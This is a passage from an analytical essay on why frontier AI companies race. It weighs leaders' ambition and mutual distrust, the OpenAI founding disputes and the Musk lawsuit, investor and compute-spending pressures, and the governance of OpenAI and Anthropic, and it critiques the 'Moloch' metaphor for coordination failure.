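If the heads of AI companies want to go fast, because they hope to win or because they think speed is good for the world, they aren't in a multipolar trap, even if everyone else is worse off. The remedy would also differ, because an agreement that binds every company would free leaders who want to slow down, but somebody would have to overrule or replace those who want to race.

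### Ambition, benefits and ideology

An ambitious leader may want to be first, to hold power, or to keep power from a particular rival. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks distrust of rivals explains a great deal. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose about Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen sums up their outlook as "who gets it is the most important thing of all". Cowen thinks it is too cynical to say that money drives them, because all three already have plenty. Each sincerely believes that his own victory would serve the world best, so he can be selfish and altruistic at the same time.

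A leader may also hurry because more people will die if AI is delayed. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of everyone alive. By this rough calculation, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. By Amodei's own estimates of the danger and of what extra research time could achieve, the hope of cures is no reason to refuse a short delay. It is a good reason to hurry only for someone who thinks the danger is tiny or that waiting wouldn't reduce it.

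Other people favour speed on principle. Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. A few thinkers go further and would accept AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this and not resist it. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk traced the whole story of OpenAI to that insult. Max Tegmark described the same quarrel in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

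There is little evidence that a wish for AI successors drives the race today. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, and Altman, Amodei and Musk all say that people should stay in control. Not all accelerationists oppose pacing. Rao (2026) defends it in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* on the grounds that "smooth AI is fast AI".

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

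Altman believed that nobody could stop AI, which is how someone in a trap would reason. But that doesn't explain why he wanted to build AI himself, when he could have tried to make Google more careful or asked governments to step in. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, the company run by Demis Hassabis that Google bought in 2014. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

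The two men had started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. By early 2017, according to OpenAI, its leaders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They discussed setting up a for-profit company and began to fight over who would control it. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive.

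Two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown it was "extremely important" to him (ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). They pointed out that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said OpenAI should not make another one possible. In the same email, they asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive and whether his goals were political. Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and told them to either do something on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He left the board in 2018.

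Competition with Google explains why OpenAI needed so much money, but not why one founder had to be in charge of it. The quarrel is therefore the best evidence that ambition helped to create the company. Musk could answer that he wanted control to keep the technology safe, which illustrates Cowen's point that such motives are hard to separate. The emails also became public through a legal dispute in which each side wanted to make the other look bad, but they are still better evidence than later memories because they date from years before the case.

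### How the lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had cared about winning the race with Google, not about OpenAI's nonprofit status. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Savitt said Musk had stopped his quarterly $5 million donations while the founders were still discussing the company's future. OpenAI had already published an email in which Musk wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it" (Fortune, 2024). Musk's lawyer said the case was about Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, not about Musk.

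On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The outcome therefore does not prove whether OpenAI's leaders kept faith with their mission.

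### Anthropic and xAI

Amodei was worried about superintelligence before he worked in the technology industry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate on the subject between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. He said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

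That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might prevent a catastrophic race by forming a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "How do we win?" Alexander describes years of conflict between Amodei's faction, which wanted more caution, and Brockman's, which usually won. Hedley's account is from memory, but if it is accurate, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was already thinking about winning when the company had few competitors and no significant product.

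Amodei and several colleagues eventually left to start Anthropic. He now describes its purpose as a "middle way" between not building AI, which he thinks would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast, which he considers reckless. In Anthropic's early days, he told a Future of Life Institute podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far larger than other organisations' (rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). In 2026 the company said that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

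Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, and later that month he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. When he announced xAI publicly that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. Altman had given him almost the same argument eight years earlier.

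### Caught in a race, or making one?

Altman, Amodei and Musk all chose to enter the AI race. None of them had customers to lose at the time, so they did not face the usual penalty for holding back. They were like people deciding whether to buy a fish farm, whereas a farmer who already owns one still suffers from the neighbours' waste after he stops polluting.

They did have something to lose if they believed that a careless rival would otherwise build AI for the whole world. Whether it made sense to enter then depends on the odds. Suppose the existing leader has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster if nobody competes with it. A newcomer makes it hurry, which raises its risk to 35 percent, but the newcomer is more careful and would have a risk of only 20 percent. If the newcomer wins with probability *w*, the overall risk is

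20*w* + 35(1 − *w*)

which is below 30 only if *w* is more than one third. These numbers are invented, but they show that being more careful than the leader isn't enough. A newcomer with little chance of winning makes everyone less safe. If the newcomer is wrong about its own care and is just as risky as its rival, its arrival raises the risk from 30 to 35 percent whoever wins.

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders fell out with OpenAI's leaders, and Musk, who founded xAI, came to distrust both Google and OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each thought they were the most careful, at least two of them were wrong.

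The events of 2022 suggest that founders can start a race. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but hadn't released it to the general public. It declared its "Code Red" only after ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had started to counter Google, made Google hurry. Google might have sped up later even without OpenAI.

Once a company has staff, customers and investors, leaving the race is much harder than staying out would have been. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that none of the AI companies can stop because of how each was founded. A company founded to build advanced AI before someone worse does would fail at that purpose if it came second, and it can nearly always find someone worse. An AI leader can therefore help start a race and later be unable to leave it.

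### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics think AI leaders warn of danger to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander calls these stories clearly false. He cites Amodei's 2013 debate and a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no link to a company. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes everyone he knows who signed it was sincere.

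Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If the warnings were advertising, leaders would sound more frightened in public than in private. Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, quotes Coxon but suspects that his resignation and Amodei's essay, which appeared a few days later, were coordinated. Kampmark gives no evidence beyond the timing, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

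People can also believe a warning and act against it. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it is "not a safe AI company". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center also accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories included Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl, Tegmark and Verdon, who wants AI to develop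 faster.

The breadth of the coalition shows how many people distrust Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the company behaves as it does. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", but didn't accuse Anthropic's leaders of lying. The business analyst Ben Thompson had made a similar point in June. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argued that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively.

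In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), longtime AGI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that people are torn between looking after themselves and serving their group. To avoid the pain of failing at either, they tell themselves they are doing both much better than they are, then explain their actions in ways that support this self-image. He finds that in the call for pacing, "sincere worry is thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest".

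Goertzel admits to the same tangle in himself. That makes the theory hard to use against Amodei in particular, because it would apply equally to someone who had founded a careful company for excellent reasons and been right. He also thinks that struggling with others over limited resources is what usually throws people off balance. On this view, competition helps cause the self-deception.

Rahulxyz, one of the critics on the forum LessWrong, says that the same chief executives signed a warning about extinction in 2023 but have since done "approximately zero" to slow down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more capable models after the September appeal. "Approximately zero" is too strong given the summer's training pauses. The continued releases also don't settle whether the leaders want to race, since a trapped company would keep releasing models until its rivals agreed to slow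 down.

Nate Soares makes a better argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He accepts that someone might build a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he thinks that person must also do everything possible "to *change the circumstances*". Even a trapped company can lobby hard for rules that bind everyone, so what it asks governments for is better evidence of what it wants than how fast it releases models.

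In October, Amodei answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its abandoned promise to pause, and its draft federal law, which would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied that buying computing power was ordinary business and that the company needed flexibility in its safety policy. He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the draft law, the remark about second place, and a letter to Congress that played down its models' hacking.

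Amodei also listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour. It had filtered its models strictly against biological weapons, delayed the release of Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and supported a California safety law, SB 53, which it wanted to be stronger. Mowshowitz accepts that these steps involved sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei noted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. A sacrifice is good evidence of a motive only if a company with a different motive wouldn't have made it, and a company that wanted power might well give up some revenue to keep the trust of governments and recruits.

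### Telling a motive from a trap

Motives are easier to tell apart when competitive pressure changes. The table shows what a company would probably do in three situations if it had only one motive.

| Situation | Trapped | Wants power | Wants the benefits soon | Wants AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its rivals fall years behind | Slows down | Keeps going until its position is secure | Keeps going unless the danger seems too great | Keeps going |
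| Everyone can join an enforceable slowdown | Joins | Joins only if the terms keep it ahead | Accepts a short delay | Refuses |
| A rival it trusts is about to win | Keeps racing if losing would ruin it | Keeps racing | Stops or helps | Stops or helps |

No company has been years ahead of its rivals recently. OpenAI came closest in 2022, when it finished training GPT-4 and then spent about six months making it safer before releasing it. A careful company with time to spare would do the same. But during those months OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which set off the rush among AI companies.

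The gap between countries is larger by one measure, computing power for AI. Parrack (2026) puts American capacity at about nine times China's in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and argues that the United States has room to slow down. If Parrack is right, an American leader who cites China as the reason to reject any slowdown is either mistaken about the danger or has another motive. The figure is less relevant to competition between American companies, whose nearest rivals are each other.

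No AI company has had the chance to accept or refuse an enforceable slowdown, but Amodei's reasons for opposing a complete stop are still informative. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be made safely, though Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. Only the first reason depends on competition. The other two would still apply if every company and country stopped on the same day, so Amodei would not want a permanent halt even if he were free to choose one. He does say he wants a slower pace, so the trap may still accurately describe his position on speed.

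In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values and cared about safety if that project came close to building AGI first. Eight years later, every leading company is still competing. If Roose and Cowen are right about how little Altman, Amodei and Musk trust each other, none of them is likely to decide that a rival deserves such help. This counts against the idea that they only want the benefits of AI soon, because a cure for cancer would help patients just as much whichever company found it.

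Cowen suggests watching how much AI companies spend on computing power, which has kept rising amid talk of a slowdown. Spending is a good test of whether the companies expect to stop, but it can't show whether they want to race, because a company racing only out of fear of its rivals would buy chips too.

### Who ends up in charge

Competition can also select for leaders who are willing to race. Suppose 20 people could start a frontier company, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding that the benefits outweigh the danger. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 88 percent. That founder may be far more ambitious or optimistic than the others, but the race that follows affects them all, and some may join it in response.

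The same sorting continues inside the companies. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei, left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon quit in 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). When the most worried people leave, the remaining employees are, on average, more comfortable with the race, even if nobody has changed their mind.

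Replacing an ambitious leader can be hard. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within five days.

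## How far do investors set the pace?

Altman's quick return to OpenAI suggests another explanation for the race. Investors in AI companies, including staff who own shares, may decide how fast the companies go. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would then have to persuade investors as well as rivals.

### Why a delay costs money

OpenAI and Anthropic could not fund the training of frontier models from their early sales, so they sold shares to investors who expected fast growth. To deliver that growth, a company signs contracts for chips and data centres years before it has the customers to pay for them. If it then delays a model, it loses revenue but still owes most of the costs, which lowers its value and makes it harder to raise money for the next model.

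OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) The sums have grown quickly since then.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year at November's rate | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |
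| Computing and infrastructure | $856 billion planned for 2026 to 2030 | $900 billion committed, $70 billion of it for the next 12 months |
| Cash flow | −$45 billion expected in 2026 | +$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |

OpenAI's spending plan comes from a July presentation described by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Its other figures are from Constantin (2026), *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. For Anthropic, the revenue figure is from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, the commitments are from Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, and the cash flow is from Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

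Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money it has committed to compute even if customers use little of its AI, while many customers can leave with little or no notice. The company told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Its commitments for the coming year average $5.8 billion a month, so they would exceed its revenue if growth stopped.

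A rough calculation shows what investors might fear from a delay. If a company's revenue doubles every year and a delay pushes the whole growth curve back by six weeks, revenue at any later date is about 8 percent lower than it would have been. If the company's value fell in proportion, Anthropic, which sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, would lose more than $100 billion in value. This probably overstates the loss, because a company can keep selling its existing models while the next one is delayed.

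Anthropic could also survive a short delay without new money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Together these would cover the coming year's computing commitments three times. A delay would be harder for OpenAI, which is spending much faster than it earns and, as Constantin reports, is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

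### The board that fired Altman

On paper, OpenAI's board was well protected from investors in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who ran it. The earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI had advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

Four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman on 17 November, and Microsoft found out only minutes before the public did. Microsoft's Satya Nadella then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had fired him left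 the board.

Microsoft didn't need a vote because it could offer the staff jobs elsewhere. If they had accepted, the directors would have been left in charge of an almost empty company.

Money may not have been the employees' main reason, though. The directors explained very little, and some of the staff may have trusted Altman more than the board. A law firm that reviewed the firing concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore good evidence that a board can lose a fight over who runs the company, but weaker evidence about what happens when a board orders a delay, because few people would resign over a model arriving six weeks late. A board also has to know about a product to delay it, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

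### What investors won in 2025

Investors had more influence over OpenAI's legal form because the company needed their next payment. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

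The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft received about 27 percent of the company and the nonprofit about 26 percent, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove directors. The attorneys general also obtained promises that a committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model and that directors must consider only the company's mission when making decisions about safety.

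Investors got a larger claim on OpenAI's profits but no formal say in when it releases a model. This fits the earlier pattern, since their influence was greatest when OpenAI needed money by a deadline. But regulators could still limit what investors got, even with billions of dollars at stake. The safety committee would find it hard to use its power if staff threatened to leave again, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

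### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic tried to settle who would control it before it sold shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, hold shares that normally carry no votes.

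Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic warned ordinary shareholders they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

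However, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the IPO price of $83, though all seven have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings. If the trust's directors ordered a long halt, the people who could overrule the trust would be among those losing money. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023.

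Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026) and that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors. They still bought $81.3 billion of shares, a record for an IPO (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Evidently, investors will accept some caution from a fast-growing company. They might have paid much less for a slow-growing one, since some had already questioned the $1.5 trillion valuation when growth slowed (Radar Digital, *Anthropic*, 2026).

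### Pressure without votes

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sell their shares or refuse to buy more. Anthropic can ignore them for a year or so, but it can't pay for $900 billion of computing power unless its revenue grows very quickly or somebody gives it more money.

OpenAI is changing its priorities even before its own IPO, planned for 2027. On 3 December Brockman told staff that their most important measure was now "time-discounted revenue", which counts money for less the later it arrives. He asked them to plan around six months instead of two years, and explained that a public company would face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" (Constantin). By this measure, delaying a model by three months for more testing lowers its value even if it earns the same amount, and safety research that never earns anything is worth nothing unless managers make an exception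 for it. Brockman exempted some long-term projects, such as developing drugs with AI.

The memo is the clearest evidence that investors affect what an AI company does, because Brockman gave the coming IPO as a reason. It doesn't show that investors make OpenAI build more dangerous models. A company chasing revenue might move engineers from training the next model to selling the current one, although Brockman also said that OpenAI would keep investing in the most advanced reasoning models. OpenAI had already said in June that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*). In September, Altman called an immediate IPO "ill-advised" in an interview published on the day he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

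Employees who hold shares are investors too. OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, after a similar $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 at $500 billion, according to *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Staff who expect the valuation to keep rising have a reason to oppose anything that would stop the rise. But those who have already sold enough shares to live on can more easily afford to object or resign.

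Customers may matter more than either group, and a company with no investors would still face pressure from them. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn). If a rival releases a better model, these businesses can switch without waiting for a contract to end. Even talk of a slowdown worried some start-ups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*).

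### Companies that pay their own way

Google and Meta are useful comparisons because they could fund years of AI research from advertising profits. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit and Meta made about $62 billion. Founders hold a majority of the votes at both companies. If the need for outside money were the main cause of the race, both should have felt free to go slowly.

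Google hurried once ChatGPT came out, though no investor had to threaten to withhold money. Investors did react when it seemed to be falling behind. In February 2023, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8 percent in a day, losing about $100 billion in value, after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Meta has refused to join a coordinated slowdown.

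Meta also shows that a falling share price has a limited effect on a founder whom nobody can outvote. In October 2022, its shares lost about a quarter of their value in one day after it forecast more heavy spending, much of it on virtual reality. Two weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, but he went on spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. Investors could push him to save money, but not to give up the project he cared about most. Amodei has less control over Anthropic than Zuckerberg has over Meta, because he shares the founders' vote with six other people and the trust elects most of the board.

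### A rival to the trap or part of it?

Companies that don't need outside money also race, but investment helps explain why so many companies can take part. Without investors, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have kept up with Google, and in models by Gan and others, more competitors make a race faster and riskier.

Most investor pressure is part of the trap. Investors prefer the company they expect to win, so a company that slows down alone loses investment as well as customers to its rivals. A shared slowdown would remove that fear, but Anthropic would still owe $900 billion and OpenAI would still be spending more than it earned. This part of the pressure is separate from the trap, and companies might need their suppliers to postpone payments before they could agree to a long slowdown.

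Some investors might even want a slowdown. In Case A, the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an investor with equal stakes in both companies expects a total of 95 if both pace, 80 if one races and 60 if both race. This investor gains nothing when one company takes customers from the other. Many pension funds own shares in several AI companies and are in roughly this position. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, but their position is different. Google competes with Anthropic, and both sell it computing power, which gives them a reason to want it to keep buying.

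Share prices offer a way to tell the two kinds of pressure apart. If investors fear only that their company will fall behind, they should dislike a delay by one company but not mind a slowdown by all of them. The little evidence so far suggests the opposite. AI-related shares fell around the world on the first Monday after Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in September (Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent at the opening on 30 November, after it announced a delay to its next training run (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

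Neither reaction shows clearly how investors respond to a delay. The shares that fell in September included those of companies that supply the AI industry and would sell less in any slowdown. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so part of the November announcement was already public. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, had doubted in September that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies weren't proposing to stop buying computing power or training models. Still, the rise in Anthropic's shares is evidence against the claim that investors punish any delay.

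Company records would be better evidence than share prices. OpenAI's planned IPO gives it a reason to hurry regardless of how close its rivals are. If it shortens its safety tests as the sale approaches, while the gap to its rivals stays the same, investors are the more likely cause. If it shortens them only after a rival releases a better model, and Google and Meta do the same, competition is the more likely cause.

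## Does the Moloch metaphor explain the AI race or only rename it?

If OpenAI shortened its safety tests because a rival had released a better model, someone would probably blame Moloch. That might be shorthand for how it happened, or it might add nothing to the facts already reported.

A good explanation of something nobody planned describes a mechanism, the steps that lead from people's choices to the result. It also says when the mechanism won't operate, and it lets us work out what would have happened in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The first person to walk through a wood takes the easiest way and flattens the undergrowth a little. This makes the same way slightly easier for the next person, and eventually a path forms that nobody designed. No path will form if the plants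 grow back faster than people tread them down. If a fallen tree had blocked the first walker, the path would be somewhere else. Someone who said that a spirit of the woods made the path would name a maker but explain none of this.

A multipolar trap in AI can meet the same standard. A company gives up some safety work because it expects to lose customers, staff or its lead otherwise. The trap doesn't arise if customers insist on the work, the company is far ahead, or its leaders never valued safety. A trapped company would keep doing the work if it could verify that its rivals were doing it too. "Moloch" explains the AI race only if it stands for claims like these and they are true.

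### Alexander's defence

Alexander, who never thought that a demon was responsible, defends the metaphor by arguing that treating the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is. An agent wants something and can change its mind. Anyone who asks what the AI race wants, or who could call it off, finds that it has no desires and that nobody is in charge of it, and has to look at the incentives instead.

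Alexander came to this view on top of a tall building in Las Vegas. An entrepreneur who expected to get slightly richer would put a giant indoor copy of ancient Rome in a desert and stock it with white tigers, though no sensible planner would. Alexander compares institutions to rivers because you can work out what people will build from their incentives, much as you can work out where water will run from the shape of the land.

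The comparison with rivers explains more than the demon does, because it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. The demon adds no predictions, but it changes where people look for causes. One reader of Alexander's essay said it had changed their view of the world, because so much of what is wrong is "the fault of no one".

This is sound advice about where to look first, but a system with nobody in charge can still contain people with very unequal influence. Unlike drivers in a traffic jam, a handful of executives could each noticeably change the speed of AI development.

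### One name for too many things

People use the Moloch metaphor to explain much more than the AI race. Mogi's *AI, Moloch, and the race to the bottom* also applies it to addictive social media and nuclear weapons, and Alexander's own examples include cancer and Congress.

*Meditations on Mot*, an essay written as a dialogue, mocks the breadth of the Moloch metaphor by proposing a second god, Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the lack of technology. Mot is to blame for every death from an incurable disease and for the absence of flying cars. One character objects that no single force is holding technology back, since science is difficult and a lack of cures is normal. The other replies that a lack of coordination is just as normal, and that people had to invent the limited company just as they had to invent the steam engine. Even Las Vegas depends on thousands of employees who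 work harder than they need to. The essay concludes that Moloch is fine as a rallying cry, but that people should stop treating it as a cause.

A concept can be broad and still explain things. Natural selection explains both the giraffe's neck and antibiotic-resistant bacteria because the same process produced both. But Alexander's list contains several processes that need different remedies, so calling them all Moloch conveys that nobody is in charge without identifying what would help.

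The comparison with Mot isn't entirely fair either. Someone who tries to leave a multipolar trap while others stay in it ends up worse off, whereas a scientist who looks for a cure usually isn't harmed if others don't look. One reader of the essay also pointed out that coordination problems often come first, because the technologies people build depend on how they coordinate. Still, "lack of coordination" explains the AI race about as little as "lack of technology" explains cancer. It is more useful to say specifically what the companies lack, such as a way to check what a rival is training or legal permission to agree on a slower pace.

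### Could anything count against it?

Critics can also complain that the metaphor fits whatever happens. Someone can blame Moloch if a company releases a model early, and conclude that the company had some slack if it waits. They can even blame Moloch if companies agree to raise prices, although those companies have escaped a trap at their customers' expense.

*Rat King 1518*, an essay critical of Alexander, argues that successful coordination can be worse than failure. Its example is leafcutter ants, which feed leaves to a fungus and eat part of what grows. The partnership is very productive, but by this account the ants get all the benefit, and the fungus is so weak that other fungi would overrun it without the ants' protection. If the fungus is being harmed, failed coordination isn't the cause. Blaming Moloch for the harms of both failed and successful coordination makes the idea impossible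 to refute.

To guard against this, the Norwegian philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster recommends in *Explaining social behavior* that scholars test a hypothesis on more than the cases that inspired it. If they have enough data, they can set some aside, explain the rest, and then see whether the explanation fits the whole. People began to blame Moloch for the AI race after the rush that followed ChatGPT, so that rush is a poor test. The pauses of 2026 are a better test, and they count against the strictest version of the idea.

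In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz checks the fourteen traps and finds evidence against the sweeping version of the idea, which shows that the idea can be tested. A more careful version would state the conditions under which competition does damage. A LessWrong post about Alexander's essay suggests that it does less when competitors need a minimum of several things at once. Substance will suffer if a politician can win on appearance alone, but both will survive if voters demand some of each. Similarly, an AI company that sells to hospitals can't give up reliability for speed, because hospitals need a model that works. But hospitals may not care how well the company guards against bioweapons, so competition could still weaken those safeguards.

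*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the trap in the country of electric shocks also depends on citizens having nobody they trust enough to talk to. Suppose a citizen tells relatives over dinner that the system is absurd. The relatives are supposed to kill the speaker, but they agree with the speaker, and none of them expects the others to kill a family member. They talk to their friends, who talk to theirs, until nobody enforces the rules. Employees of rival AI companies can talk to each other more easily than their chief executives can, and the July statement on pacing was a public version of that conversation.

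### A purpose that nobody has

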